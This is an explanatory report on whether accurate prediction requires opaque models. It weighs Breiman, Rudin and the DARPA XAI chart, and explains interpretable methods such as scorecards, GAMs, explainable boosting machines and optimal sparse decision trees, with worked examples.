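# Does accuracy require opacity? The evidence on interpretable and black-box models

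## The claim that opaque models are more accurate

A machine learning model is a rule that a computer fits to past examples and then applies to new cases. It might estimate the chance that a person will default on a loan from their age, income and payment history, or identify a bird from a photograph. Some models are short enough to read. A small decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions ending in a prediction, and anyone can trace a case through it by hand. Other models combine the votes of hundreds of trees, or pass the input through a neural network, which is a set of simple calculating units with thousands or billions of adjustable connections. A model is opaque, or a black box, if people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. It is interpretable if its builders have limited its form so that a person can read how it reaches each output. What counts as readable depends on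 the reader and the task.

Many people who build or study predictive models believe that opaque models are more accurate. In its strongest form, the claim is that a model predicts best when people interfere with it least, so the logic of the best models must be beyond human understanding. This view has a reasonable argument behind it, because most things worth predicting have complicated causes. Someone who insists on a readable model rules out every pattern too complicated to read before looking at any data, and having fewer models to choose from cannot make the best available one more accurate.

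*Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Crook, Schlüter and Speith, 2023) describes some historical support for the argument. In image recognition and language processing, researchers spent decades designing by hand the features that a model should look for, with disappointing results. Performance rose when neural networks began to find their own features during training. Crook, Schlüter and Speith think these networks exploit "hidden patterns", complex combinations of inputs that carry real information and that nobody has managed to write down. They think the claim holds only for some tasks.

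### Measuring accuracy

Accuracy in this debate means accuracy on data that were not used to train the model, as Grote and Buchholz make explicit in *Shaking up the dogma*. A model that had only memorised past borrowers would predict their outcomes perfectly but would be useless for a new borrower. Modellers therefore set some cases aside, fit the model to the rest, and compare its predictions for the held-out cases with what happened.

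Suppose a lender keeps a table with one row per borrower and columns for age, income and missed payments. This is tabular data, in which each column has a meaning before any model is trained. The lender tests a model on five held-out borrowers, two of whom defaulted. The model gives the defaulters risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and gives the three who repaid 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the lender predicts default for scores above 0.5, three of the five predictions are correct, an accuracy of 60 per cent. A model that predicts repayment for everyone also gets 60 per cent.

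The two models are not equally good, and a second measure, the AUC, distinguishes them. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case (here a defaulter) above a random negative one, so a perfect ranking scores 1. The first model ranks the defaulter higher in five of the six pairs of one defaulter and one repayer, which makes its AUC 5/6, or about 0.83. The lazy model gives everybody the same score and can only guess, so its AUC is 0.5.

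If a hundred borrowers are identical in every column of the data and seventy of them will repay, no model can tell them apart. The best any model can do is predict that all of them will repay, which is right for seventy. A one-line rule can do this as well as a forest of a thousand trees. Statisticians call an outcome like this noisy because the available inputs do not fully determine it.

The accuracy gap is the difference in accuracy between the best black-box model and the best interpretable model on the same data. If the black box correctly classifies 168 of 200 held-out borrowers and the interpretable model 166, the gap is one percentage point. That difference of two borrowers could easily reverse in another sample of 200.

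### Complex, secret and explained models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) distinguishes two kinds of black box, functions too complicated for anyone to comprehend and functions that a company keeps secret. A neural network is of the first kind, and remains opaque even if every connection is public. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, is of the second. Judging from its documentation, Rudin thinks people could understand it if the company released it. Secrecy can also encourage complexity, because a company has a reason to complicate a secret formula that outsiders could otherwise easily reverse-engineer.

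Unlike complexity, secrecy has no direct bearing on accuracy, since publishing a secret formula doesn't change its outputs. Defenders of secrecy argue that people would game a score if they could see how it was calculated. Rudin answers that gaming a well-designed score should be harmless, since raising one's credit score ought to require becoming more creditworthy. This dispute is about how applicants behave once they know the rules, and it gives no reason to think that a hidden formula fits the data better than a published one.

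A post-hoc explanation is an account of what a black box did, produced by a separate method after training. Rudin objects that such an explanation cannot be fully faithful, because one that matched the model everywhere could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases. Even one that closely matches the model's outputs can mislead about how the model reached them. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple formula that included race and accused the score of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well not depend on race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. Crook and colleagues are more hopeful about explanations that draw on a network's internals, some of which have passed tests of faithfulness that others failed. They add that even an incomplete explanation can expose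 a fault. This disagreement matters little for the question of accuracy, because adding an explanation doesn't change a black box's predictions, and any comparison should still count the model as opaque.

### Breiman's dilemma

The present debate goes back to "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures" (2001), in which the Berkeley statistician Leo Breiman divided his profession into two camps. Data modellers, by his estimate 98 per cent of statisticians, assume a formula for how nature produced the data and then estimate its coefficients. Algorithmic modellers treat nature's mechanism as unknown and judge a model by its errors on held-out cases. Breiman, who had spent thirteen years as a consultant, sided with the algorithmic modellers. He argued that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods", a problem he called the Occam dilemma.

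His main example was the random forest, a method that grows many decision trees, with some randomness in each, and combines their predictions by vote. He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. The forest made fewer errors on held-out data than the single tree on all ten data sets, but the margins varied widely. The error rate fell from 12.4 to 3.4 per cent in recognising printed letters, but only from 25.3 to 24.2 per cent in predicting diabetes from eight measurements. This is roughly what one would expect if noise limits the accuracy of both models, although on a data set of glass types the forest still erred 22 per cent of the time and yet beat the single tree by more than eight percentage points.

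In one medical example, the gap in accuracy depended on which readable model was used. Breiman had records of 155 hepatitis patients with 19 measurements each. Predicting that everyone survives gives an error of 20.6 per cent. Logistic regression, a standard formula that weights and adds the inputs, reduced this to 17.4 per cent, and a random forest reduced it to 12.3. But the forest also showed that two measurements carried nearly all the information, and logistic regression on just one of them had an error of 15.7 per cent. This simpler model closed a third of the gap with the forest, though Breiman chose the measurement after seeing results on the same patients, so its true error may be higher. He still wanted to understand the models, but advised going for accuracy first and then finding out why the model works.

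Breiman's paper was published with comments from other statisticians, including Bruce Hoadley, whose experience contradicted the dilemma between accuracy and interpretability. Hoadley worked at Fair, Isaac, a credit-scoring company whose clients insisted on models they could read. It sold scorecards, which add up points for each characteristic of a borrower. Scorecards are a form of generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per input, each of which can be plotted and read. On one data set, Hoadley's scorecard with 27 characteristics slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. He joked about a "Ping-Pong theorem", in which Breiman and the company could each beat the other's best result after seeing it, Breiman with a forest and the company with a scorecard. Breiman called the company's method an exception, and wrote that interpretability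 was a secondary goal in credit rating and stock prediction. Hoadley's evidence is thin by present standards, since he gave no error rates and his employer sold scorecards, but it did come from a direct comparison on real data.

Another commentator, Brad Efron, wrote that researchers can easily cheat without meaning to by tuning the exciting new method more carefully than the dull old one. This concern applies to almost every comparison of this kind.

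### The DARPA chart

The best-known picture of the claim comes from DARPA, the American defence research agency. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), its August 2016 call for proposals for a programme on AI systems that could explain themselves, the agency asserted an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. It placed deep learning (neural networks of many layers) at the accurate extreme and decision trees at the explainable one, but offered no data for this.

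The chart appeared a day later in slides for prospective applicants, Gunning's (2016) *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. It places the names of familiar techniques on a plot of accuracy against explainability. The axes have no scale, no data set is named, and the word "notional" appears beside the chart. Rudin reprinted it as a fictional depiction and correctly objected that no data had generated it. She gave the call for proposals as its source, but the chart is not among the figures in the call's technical part.

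DARPA was fairly open that the chart was a notional graph. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) reprinted it with that description and softened the text from "there is" a tension to "there seems to be" one. Turek's slides for a National Academies event in July 2021, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, still carried the label. The agency also did not present the trade-off as a law. Gunning's version of the chart includes a "new approach" meant to yield more explainable models while keeping performance high, so he presumably thought this was possible. The chart records what informed people at DARPA believed about the techniques of 2016. It does not show how large the gap was or on what kinds of data it appeared.

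### Rudin's reply

Rudin calls it a myth that there is *necessarily* a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, which leaves open that there is one in some cases. Her evidence concerns structured data with meaningful features, roughly what this report means by tabular data. She writes that once analysts have prepared such data properly, complex classifiers such as deep networks and random forests often perform no significantly better than much simpler ones, such as logistic regression or short lists of rules.

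She also criticizes how people make the comparison. The chart seems to show several algorithms run once on a fixed data set, and she asks whether it would be fair to compare a decision-tree method from 1984 with deep learning from 2018. In real projects, the analyst fits a model, examines the results, corrects the data and fits it again. Her own example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, with records dating back to the nineteenth century. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent. Reading the models improved accuracy more, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the records were produced. This is only one project, reported by the leading advocate of readable models, but the mechanism is plausible.

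Rudin (2025) returned to Breiman's 2001 "Two Cultures" paper in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. She argues that Breiman saw a conflict between simplicity and accuracy because he had only very plain models in mind, namely linear formulas and trees grown by CART, the 1984 algorithm he helped invent. CART builds and prunes a tree by rules of thumb and never searches for the best tree overall, so an accurate small tree may exist even when CART fails to find one. Rudin counts a model as simple if it fits on a sheet of paper, which includes GAMs and properly optimised trees. She expects such models to do well on noisy problems because many different models perform about equally on them, and some of those models are likely to be readable.

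In the same essay, Rudin states the limits of her thesis more clearly than in the earlier one. The label on a photograph of a chair is not noisy, because the photograph always contains a chair, and she grants that enormously complex networks dominate computer vision and language. This brings her closer to Crook and colleagues than the slogans on either side suggest. They still disagree about whether readable models could ever catch up in those fields. Rudin had earlier suggested that a readable model might also find a pattern that a black box can exploit. Crook and colleagues reply that decades of failed attempts make this unlikely where the raw inputs are pixels or fragments of words, since people recognise a face or a sentence without being able to state how they do it.

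### Three kinds of human interference

The strong claim is that people should interfere as little as possible. But they can interfere in at least three places, and evidence about one does little to settle whether they should interfere in the others.

People can put their own knowledge into training. In the 1970s Breiman worked on a project to detect chlorine in chemical compounds from their mass spectra, which record the weights of the fragments a molecule breaks into. Standard methods worked badly on spectra of varying length, so the project turned chemists' knowledge of the marks chlorine leaves into 1,500 yes-or-no questions and let a decision tree choose among them. The tree was right about 95 per cent of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without. Human knowledge can also help an opaque model. On handwritten postal codes, a neural network handcrafted to the data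 erred on 5.1 per cent of digits, against 6.2 per cent for an ordinary random forest. The later history of vision and language is evidence against building in human knowledge, as are systems that learn games without human examples. Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" has made cases of this sort famous. All of this evidence concerns where a model's knowledge should come from, and a system that learns with no human examples could still, in principle, end up with a rule that people can read.

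Restricting a model's form so that people can read it need not involve any knowledge of the subject. Rudin gives a three-rule list for predicting re-arrest that looks like an experienced practitioner's rule of thumb, but an algorithm picked every rule from data. The accuracy gap measures only the accuracy lost to this restriction. The evidence on this gap consists of mathematical results about simple and complex families of models, benchmarks across many tabular datasets, comparisons on medical, criminal justice and credit data, and attempts to build readable models for images and language.

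Finally, people can override a model's output. A judge who sees a COMPAS score may have to adjust for the seriousness of the current crime, which the score does not take into account. Rudin thinks this is harder when the judge cannot see what has already gone into the score. Experiments with people who use model outputs would be needed to show whether such adjustments make decisions better or worse. If they showed that overriding does harm, that would be a reason to leave the output alone, whether it came from a scorecard or a neural network.

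### What would refute the claim

"Opaque models are more accurate" can mean that accuracy requires opacity, that opaque models are usually more accurate, or that opacity itself makes models accurate. People confuse these three claims, which need quite different evidence.

If a task requires opacity, no readable model can match the best opaque one on it, so a single readable model that does so on held-out data refutes the claim for that task. The same follows from Grote and Buchholz's definition of a trade-off as a choice between two goods that one cannot have together, since a model that offers both removes the trade-off. Hoadley's scorecard matched his colleague's network on one set of credit data, though that network may not have been the best opaque model possible, and the result does not extend to tasks such as classifying photographs. Crook and colleagues limit their claim to "some real-world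 tasks", so no number of successful scorecards could refute it, because the tasks in question may be different ones. Showing that a task does require opacity is just as hard. Repeated failures by capable people are evidence that no good readable model exists, but the search method may be at fault, as Rudin says of CART.

The claim that opaque models are *usually* more accurate covers a whole range of tasks, so one interpretable model that matches an opaque one does not refute it. Breiman could consistently treat Hoadley's case as an exception. Refuting the claim would require a representative collection of tasks, with equal care spent on both kinds of model, in which opaque models were more accurate on no more than half the tasks. Breiman's results on ten data sets support the claim, but he compared forests only with CART trees. Published comparisons may also favour opaque models because,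 as Rudin says, reviewers often reject papers that report little or no gain, which gives authors an incentive to choose favourable data sets and to tune their own method harder than its rivals. The answer will also depend on which tasks are included, since a hundred tabular data sets and a hundred image problems could well give opposite results. Even if opaque models are usually more accurate, the difference may be very small.

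If opacity itself caused accuracy, making a model harder to read, with everything else held fixed, would make it predict better. Releasing a secret formula is a trivial counterexample, since it makes the model less opaque without changing its accuracy. Hoadley found a better one: scorecards with anywhere from 27 to 36 characteristics performed the same on his test sample, so the added complexity did not improve accuracy. In New York, accuracy rose because people could read the models. A more plausible cause of accuracy is flexibility, the range of patterns a model can fit, and flexible models are often hard to read. Effort may also contribute. Rudin observes that researchers now train in deep learning and seldom in interpretable methods, and that standard software offers little help with the latter, so some of any accuracy gap may reflect how much work each approach has received.

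## How models are built to be both readable and accurate

Breiman found a gap in accuracy between his forests and two readable models, CART trees and logistic regression, while Hoadley found none between a neural network and a scorecard. They disagree partly because they chose different readable models, and several kinds are available for tabular data. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a 2021 survey by Rudin, Chen and colleagues, places three families one inside another. Every scorecard is a linear model and every linear model is a GAM, so the best GAM must fit the training data at least as well as the best scorecard. Decision trees and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, are outside these three families.

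### Scorecards

A scorecard is a linear model whose weights are small whole numbers. The user adds up the points for every statement that is true of a person and looks up the total in a table of risks. In *FasterRisk*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) built one from records of Florida defendants to predict whether a person will be arrested within two years of release. It has seven statements, three about prior offences and four about age, such as "age 33 or under", which is worth 2 points.

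The statements overlap, so their points add up. A defendant aged 20 or under satisfies all four age statements and gets 10 points. The total drops to 6 at ages 21 to 23, 4 at ages 24 to 33, 2 at ages 34 to 52, and 0 from age 53. Having no prior offences gives −8 points, one or two give −6, three to seven give −3, and more than seven give 0.

A 30-year-old with one prior offence scores 4 − 6 = −2, which the table converts to a risk of 42.7 per cent. At 40 the same person would score −4, a risk of 29.3 per cent. The user needs only the table, whose values follow the formula 1/(1 + e^(−(s + 1)/3.4)), where s is the score.

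Such cards go back at least to the 1920s, and experts often wrote them without any data. The obvious way to build one from data is to fit a linear model and round its weights, but rounding can distort the model. Liu and colleagues give an example whose weights begin 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15. Rounding turns these into 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which drops three of these inputs and makes the largest weight equal to the third largest. Multiplying the weights by 3.4 before rounding gives 5, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, which keeps the proportions about right. Dividing the total by 3.4 then restores the original scale.

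The FasterRisk algorithm automates this. It adds inputs one at a time, keeping the ten best partial models at each step, until it has a small set of inputs that predicts well with unrounded weights. It then swaps single inputs to find other sets that do almost as well. For each set, it tries about twenty multipliers for the weights and rounds the multiplied weights one by one, choosing at each step the rounding that should harm the fit least. This produces a pool of scorecards, from which the user can pick the one that makes most sense.

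### Generalized additive models

A GAM has the form

g(E[y]) = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fp(xp).

Here y is the outcome and E[y] its expected value, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the probability of yes. The constant b sets a baseline, and each f is a curve that depends on only one input. The link function g converts between the sum, which can be any number, and the probability p, which must stay between 0 and 1. g is usually the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The Florida scorecard is a GAM of this kind in which both curves are step functions.

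Suppose someone fits a GAM with finer curves to the same task (the numbers are invented). The baseline is −0.2, and the curve for prior offences is −0.4 at one offence. The age curve falls and then flattens, with values of 1.6 at age 20, 0.3 at 30, −0.3 at 40, −0.6 at 50, and −0.8 at both 60 and 70. For the 30-year-old with one prior offence, the sum is −0.2 − 0.4 + 0.3 = −0.3, and the risk is 1/(1 + e^0.3), or 43 per cent. Anyone with the two plots can read off these contributions and see that age raised the estimate while the short record lowered it.

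An ordinary linear model must replace the age curve with a straight line. The least-squares line fitted to the curve at these six ages falls by about 0.045 a year. The table gives each model's predicted risk for a person with one prior offence.

| Age | Scorecard | GAM with an age curve | Straight line in age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 81% | 73% | 60% |
| 30 | 43% | 43% | 49% |
| 40 | 29% | 29% | 38% |
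| 50 | 29% | 23% | 28% |
| 60 | 19% | 20% | 20% |
| 70 | 19% | 20% | 14% |

If the curve is right, the line puts the 20-year-old's risk 13 points too low and the 40-year-old's 9 points too high. It also keeps falling after 60, when the real risk has stopped changing. A linear model fitted mostly to young defendants would have a steeper line, with smaller errors for the young and larger ones for the old. The scorecard avoids these errors, but its estimates change in abrupt steps, such as a drop from 29 to 19 per cent on a person's fifty-third birthday. Rudin writes that she knows of no criminal justice or healthcare model in which a straight line in age is appropriate. This is one reason she thinks Breiman's idea of a simple model was too narrow.

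Fitting a straight line to a curved relationship can also distort the weights of other inputs. If one group of defendants is younger on average, a model with the wrong curve for age can improve its fit by giving some weight to group membership. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, argue that ProPublica's conclusion about race and COMPAS depended on assuming that scores change linearly with age. They plotted COMPAS scores against age and found that the lower edge of the plot fell by 0.056 a year up to about age 33, by 0.032 a year up to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. Once they subtracted this curve, the rest of the score did not necessarily depend on race. They call the curve a conjecture because the formula is secret and they had only some of its inputs.

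### Explainable boosting machines

Statisticians traditionally built the curves of a GAM from smooth, fairly simple functions. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds them from thousands of tiny decision trees. It uses a restricted form of boosting, in which each new tree is trained to correct the errors left by the trees before it. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues released the EBM as free software in *InterpretML* (2019).

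*Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (Nori, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) describes the training procedure. The algorithm sorts each numerical input into bins with about the same number of cases in each, and starts with every curve flat at zero. It then fits a small tree to the outcome using only the first input. Suppose that input is age, and the tree finds that the current predictions are too low by 0.20 on average for people under 25 and too high by 0.10 for people over 40. The algorithm multiplies these corrections by a low learning rate, typically 0.01, so it raises the age curve by 0.002 for people under 25 and lowers it by 0.001 for people over 40. It then fits a tree to the remaining error using the second input, and goes through all the other inputs in the same way before returning to age.

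The low learning rate matters when inputs carry much of the same information, as age and years of work experience do. If the algorithm applied each correction in full, whichever input came first would absorb nearly all of the shared effect. With tiny corrections over many rounds, the algorithm alternates between the two inputs, so their order in the table hardly matters. In 2019, Nori and colleagues recommended 5,000 rounds for the best results, along with averaging over many models fitted to random samples of the data.

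With fourteen inputs, 5,000 rounds produce 70,000 trees, far more than in a typical random forest. An EBM remains readable because each tree uses only one input, so the algorithm can add up all 5,000 age trees into a single curve, which works as a lookup table with one number per bin. A random forest is hard to read more because its trees mix inputs than because it has many trees. A single tree may split on age, then income, then missed payments, so the forest has no separate age curve to extract.

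A plain GAM cannot express that prior offences count for more in older defendants than in younger ones, because it adds the age curve and the offence curve. EBMs can therefore include a limited number of pair terms, each depending on two inputs. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) describes how the algorithm first fits all the single-input curves. It then selects the most useful pairs, up to a number that the user sets, and trains them in the same round-robin way. A reader can view each pair term as a heatmap, a grid of colours with one input along each side. According to *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), the procedure also shifts every curve so that its average over the training data is zero. A positive value then means that the input raises the prediction above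 the baseline.

### Greedy and optimal decision trees

Decision trees handle combinations of inputs more naturally, since each question can depend on the answers before it. Finding a good tree is difficult. CART builds one from the top down. It picks the question that best separates the outcomes at that step, splits the cases by their answers, repeats this in each branch, and then prunes the tree. Computer scientists call such a method greedy because it takes the best immediate step and never revises it.

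Suppose borrowers default when they have either a new job or a new address, but not both, and each is true of half the borrowers independently of the other. Neither fact alone helps predict default. A greedy algorithm will therefore start with a third input that is slightly correlated with default, such as age. It must then split on job and address separately in each age branch, which can take eight leaves (the end points where a tree makes its predictions). The best tree splits only on job and address and needs four leaves.

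An optimal sparse tree is the one that minimises a score for the whole tree. Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019), in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, use

R = share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves,

where λ is a penalty chosen by the user. With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf is worth having only if it corrects more than one case in a hundred. Rudin, Chen and colleagues give an example from Monk 2, a small artificial data set. CART produced a tree with 16 leaves that was right on 75.7 per cent of the training cases and 69.4 per cent of the test cases. An optimal-tree algorithm called GOSDT found one with 9 leaves that was right on 81.1 and 73.2 per cent. With a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, the CART tree would score 0.243 + 0.16 = 0.403 and the smaller tree 0.189 + 0.09 = 0.279. The more readable tree was also the more accurate, though this is one artificial problem picked to make the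 point.

There are too many possible trees to check them all. Hu and colleagues calculate that ten yes-or-no inputs allow about five million trees with up to three levels of questions, and about 10^21 with up to four. Their algorithm uses branch and bound, which discards large families of trees without examining their members. Say the best tree so far scores 0.279, and the algorithm reaches a six-leaf tree in which the leaves that will not be split further already misclassify 23 per cent of all cases. Any tree grown from this one will keep those errors and have at least six leaves. Its score will be at least 0.23 + 0.06 = 0.29, which is worse than 0.279, so the algorithm discards the whole family.

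Other bounds help too. For example, when cases have identical inputs but different outcomes, the algorithm can count the unavoidable errors in advance. When the search finishes, it has proved that no tree built from the yes-or-no questions it received has a better score on the training data. The guarantee does not extend to new data. Someone has to turn a numerical input such as age into questions like "over 50?" beforehand. Too few thresholds may lose accuracy, and too many make the search unmanageable.

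These methods have not worked well with hundreds of inputs or with deep trees. The algorithm in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) searches thoroughly near the top of a tree and greedily below, because greedy choices reduce accuracy mostly near the top and very little near the leaves. Citing earlier comparisons, the paper puts the average gap between greedy and optimal trees at 1 to 2 percentage points, and at as much as 10 on some data sets. An average improvement of that size would have closed the one-point gap between tree and forest on Breiman's diabetes data, but not the nine-point gap on printed letters. Rudin is right that Breiman shouldn't have treated CART as the best a tree can do, but better trees would probably not have overturned all his results.

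### Symbolic regression

Symbolic regression searches for the shape of the model as well as the details, whereas the families described so far fix the shape in advance. It tries combinations of inputs, constants and operations such as addition, division and square roots, and looks for a short formula that fits the data. Given a table of people's weights, heights and body mass indices, it could find that the index is weight divided by height squared. A GAM that adds a weight curve and a height curve could only approximate this.

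*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compares sixteen readable methods, including a symbolic regression program called PySR, which is used only for predicting numerical quantities. The paper classes PySR's formulas with decision trees as models that a person can work through from start to finish. It classes linear models and GAMs as readable in a different sense, because a person can understand each part without following the whole calculation. Both kinds of readability can require extra computing time, as searching for a short formula or an optimal tree is slower than fitting a standard model.

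### What people choose and what the algorithm finds

In all these methods, people restrict the form of the model and an algorithm finds the content. For the Florida scorecard, people set the number of statements at seven and required the points to be small whole numbers. The algorithm selected the ages 20, 23, 33 and 52 and the points that go with them. For an optimal tree, the user sets the penalty per leaf and the algorithm picks the questions. Rudin, Chen and colleagues write the general problem as minimising error plus C times a penalty for being hard to read, where C is how much accuracy the user would give up for readability. If C is zero and there are no other restrictions, this is ordinary machine learning.

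People can also build knowledge of the subject into a model and combine it with patterns they see in another model's plots. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) allowed the predicted risk of reoffending only to fall with age, because earlier studies and criminological theory pointed that way, and only to rise with criminal history, because that seemed intuitive. It set the thresholds for its simpler models where the curves in EBM plots changed sharply.

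Restricting a curve to a more plausible shape can remove a real effect. Rudin, Chen and colleagues report that smoothing can reduce accuracy, and that earlier researchers found a jump in mortality at around retirement age that a rule requiring smooth curves would have blurred. They suggest using a smooth curve plus a separate step at retirement, but currently somebody has to notice the jump and add the step by hand. Nori, Caruana and colleagues point out that a user can also correct a suspected error after training by editing an EBM's curve directly, which is hard to do in a forest because no single part of it contains the effect of age.

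### When these models stop being readable

A model can belong to one of these families and still be hard to read. A tree with ten levels of questions can have 1,024 leaves. Babbar and colleagues cite studies in which people found trees with fewer leaves easier to understand, and preferred deep trees to shallow ones when the number of leaves was the same. A scorecard with points of 53.2, 41.1 and −61.8 is as linear as one with 4, 2 and −6, but few people could use it without a calculator.

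GAMs become hard to read more gradually as they gain inputs. Each curve stays clear, but a model with 300 inputs has 300 curves, and Rudin, Chen and colleagues concede that analysing them all could be overwhelming. The number of possible pairs grows faster, from 435 with 30 inputs to 44,850 with 300, so EBMs include only some pair terms. Even these make the model harder to read, because the effect of age, for example, is then spread across the age curve and every heatmap that involves age.

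Correlated inputs cause a subtler problem, which can arise with only two curves. Suppose everyone in a data set began driving at 18, so years of driving always equals age minus 18. A GAM could put the whole effect in the age curve, put it all in the driving curve, or divide it between them. The predictions would be the same in every case, but readers would draw different conclusions about which input matters. An EBM tends to divide the effect, which is a reasonable convention but doesn't show which input is responsible. Liu and colleagues note that highly correlated inputs can also produce many small scorecards of nearly equal quality.

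The correlated input may also be missing from the data. Rudin, Wang and Coker make this objection to an earlier attempt to reconstruct COMPAS with a GAM. The data for that attempt lacked many of the questionnaire answers that go into the score, and if those answers vary with age, the fitted age curve would have absorbed part of their effect. A GAM's age curve shows exactly how the GAM uses age, but it may not accurately show how age affects the outcome or how another model uses it.

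There is no agreed limit on how large an interpretable model can be. Billa and colleagues measure interpretability by proxies such as the number of leaves or non-zero weights, and don't rank different families of model by readability because they see no objective way to do so. Rudin, Chen and colleagues accept that making a model smaller almost always reduces its accuracy somewhat, particularly when it is already very small. They deny that this is a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, since the smallest model isn't always the easiest to understand. Their position is consistent, but it means that the accuracy gap depends on how large a model one is willing to call readable. Someone who accepts an EBM with 300 curves should expect a smaller gap than someone who insists on a card with five lines.

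## What can be proved about the cost of a simple model

Whether the limit is a card with five lines or a model with 300 curves, insisting on readability shrinks the set of models to choose from. The basic argument that this costs accuracy needs nothing else. Let H be the set of all models under consideration and H_I the subset that someone accepts as interpretable. Every model in H_I is also in H, so

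lowest error in H ≤ lowest error in H_I.

*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) starts from this inequality. It holds under any definition of interpretability, provided that someone can sort the models in H into readable and unreadable ones without relying on the training data.

If one of the best models in H is readable, the two sides are equal and the restriction does not reduce accuracy. The inequality also compares the best possible model in each class, which nobody has. A modeller has a limited sample and limited computing time, and uses the model that the training procedure finds.

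### Why the larger class can lose

Dziugaite and colleagues trace the error of a trained model to several sources. Approximation error is the lowest error that any model in the class could reach on new cases. Estimation error is the extra error from choosing a model using a limited sample, in which some models look better than they are. Optimisation error arises when the search fails to find the model that fits the sample best. The inequality concerns only approximation error.

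In an invented example, suppose the best readable model is wrong on 12 per cent of new cases and the best model of any kind on 10 per cent. With 500 training cases, estimation error adds 1 percentage point for the readable model and 5 for the unrestricted model, so the readable model has the lower error rate, 13 per cent against 15. Estimation error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. With 50,000 cases it is ten times smaller, and the unrestricted model has the lower error rate, 10.5 per cent against 12.1.

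The standard guarantee behind this square root is that, with probability 1 − δ, the training error of every model in a class lies within roughly

√((d + ln(1/δ)) / m)

of its true error, up to a constant factor. Here m is the number of training cases and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the models in the class can label in every possible way. A subset of a class cannot have a larger VC dimension than the class itself, so a restriction never weakens the guarantee. It also brings little benefit once m far exceeds the VC dimension of the larger class. Breiman's small hepatitis data set may illustrate the opposite situation, since logistic regression on one measurement is a special case of logistic regression on all 19 and yet made fewer errors.

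Finding a readable rule can be harder than finding a less readable one that predicts equally well. Consider a rule of the form "flag the claim if (A and B) or (C and D) or (E and F)". Dziugaite and colleagues repeat a known result that no efficient algorithm can always find a good rule of this form, even when a perfect one exists, unless RP and NP are the same class of computational problems, which most computer scientists believe is false. The task becomes feasible if the algorithm can return a longer rule that uses "and" to join many small conditions such as "A or C or E". With 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are (2 × 20)³ = 64,000 such conditions. The long rule can make the same predictions as the short one, so in this case readability requires more computing time but, in principle, no loss of accuracy. The extra time can be large in practice too. In the comparison by Billa and colleagues,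 the optimal-tree algorithm GOSDT needed up to a hundred times as much computing time as ordinary decision trees.

### A task that defeats additive models

For some tasks a readable class has a very high approximation error. One is the earlier example of borrowers who default if they have a new job or a new address but not both, a pattern called exclusive-or. An additive model, such as a scorecard or a GAM without pair terms, gives *a* points for a new job and *c* points for a new address. The defaulters then score *a* or *c*, and the repayers score 0 or *a* + *c*. If *a* and *c* are both positive, every defaulter ranks above the repayers with 0 points and below the repayers with *a* + *c*. The model ranks a random defaulter above a random repayer exactly half the time, which is an AUC of 0.5. The AUC is the same if *a* or *c* is negative or zero. Ordinary logistic regression would estimate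 everybody's risk at 50 per cent.

The four-leaf tree makes no errors on these borrowers, and neither does a GAM with one pair term for the two facts. How far the additive model falls short of them depends on the measure. With a suitable cut-off, an additive score can flag everyone for whom at least one of the two facts is true, which is correct for three of the four equally large groups. The additive model is therefore right for 75% of borrowers, 25 percentage points fewer than the tree, but its AUC is 0.5, no better than guessing.

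The loss of accuracy in this example comes from the additive form, and trees have a similar weakness. If default depended on whether an odd number of ten facts were true, an error-free tree would need 1,024 leaves, even though the rule can be stated in one sentence.

### Simple rules for ranking applicants

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, proved a more general drawback of simple models. They consider a college, employer or lender that ranks applicants and admits a certain share from the top. Each applicant has a list of yes-or-no features and belongs to an advantaged or a disadvantaged group. A function f gives the applicant's true quality, which depends on the features and not on the group. A simple rule divides the applicants into cells, each defined by the values of some features and ignoring the rest, like the leaves of a decision tree. It scores everyone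 in a cell at the cell's average quality, and at least one cell must contain applicants of different quality.

The theorem is that for every such rule there is another that does at least as well at every admission rate, both in the average quality of the people admitted and in the share who come from the disadvantaged group. At some admission rate it does strictly better on both. The proof assumes that if features x make for higher quality than features x′, the ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged applicants is also higher at x. It also assumes that different sets of applicants never happen to have the same average quality.

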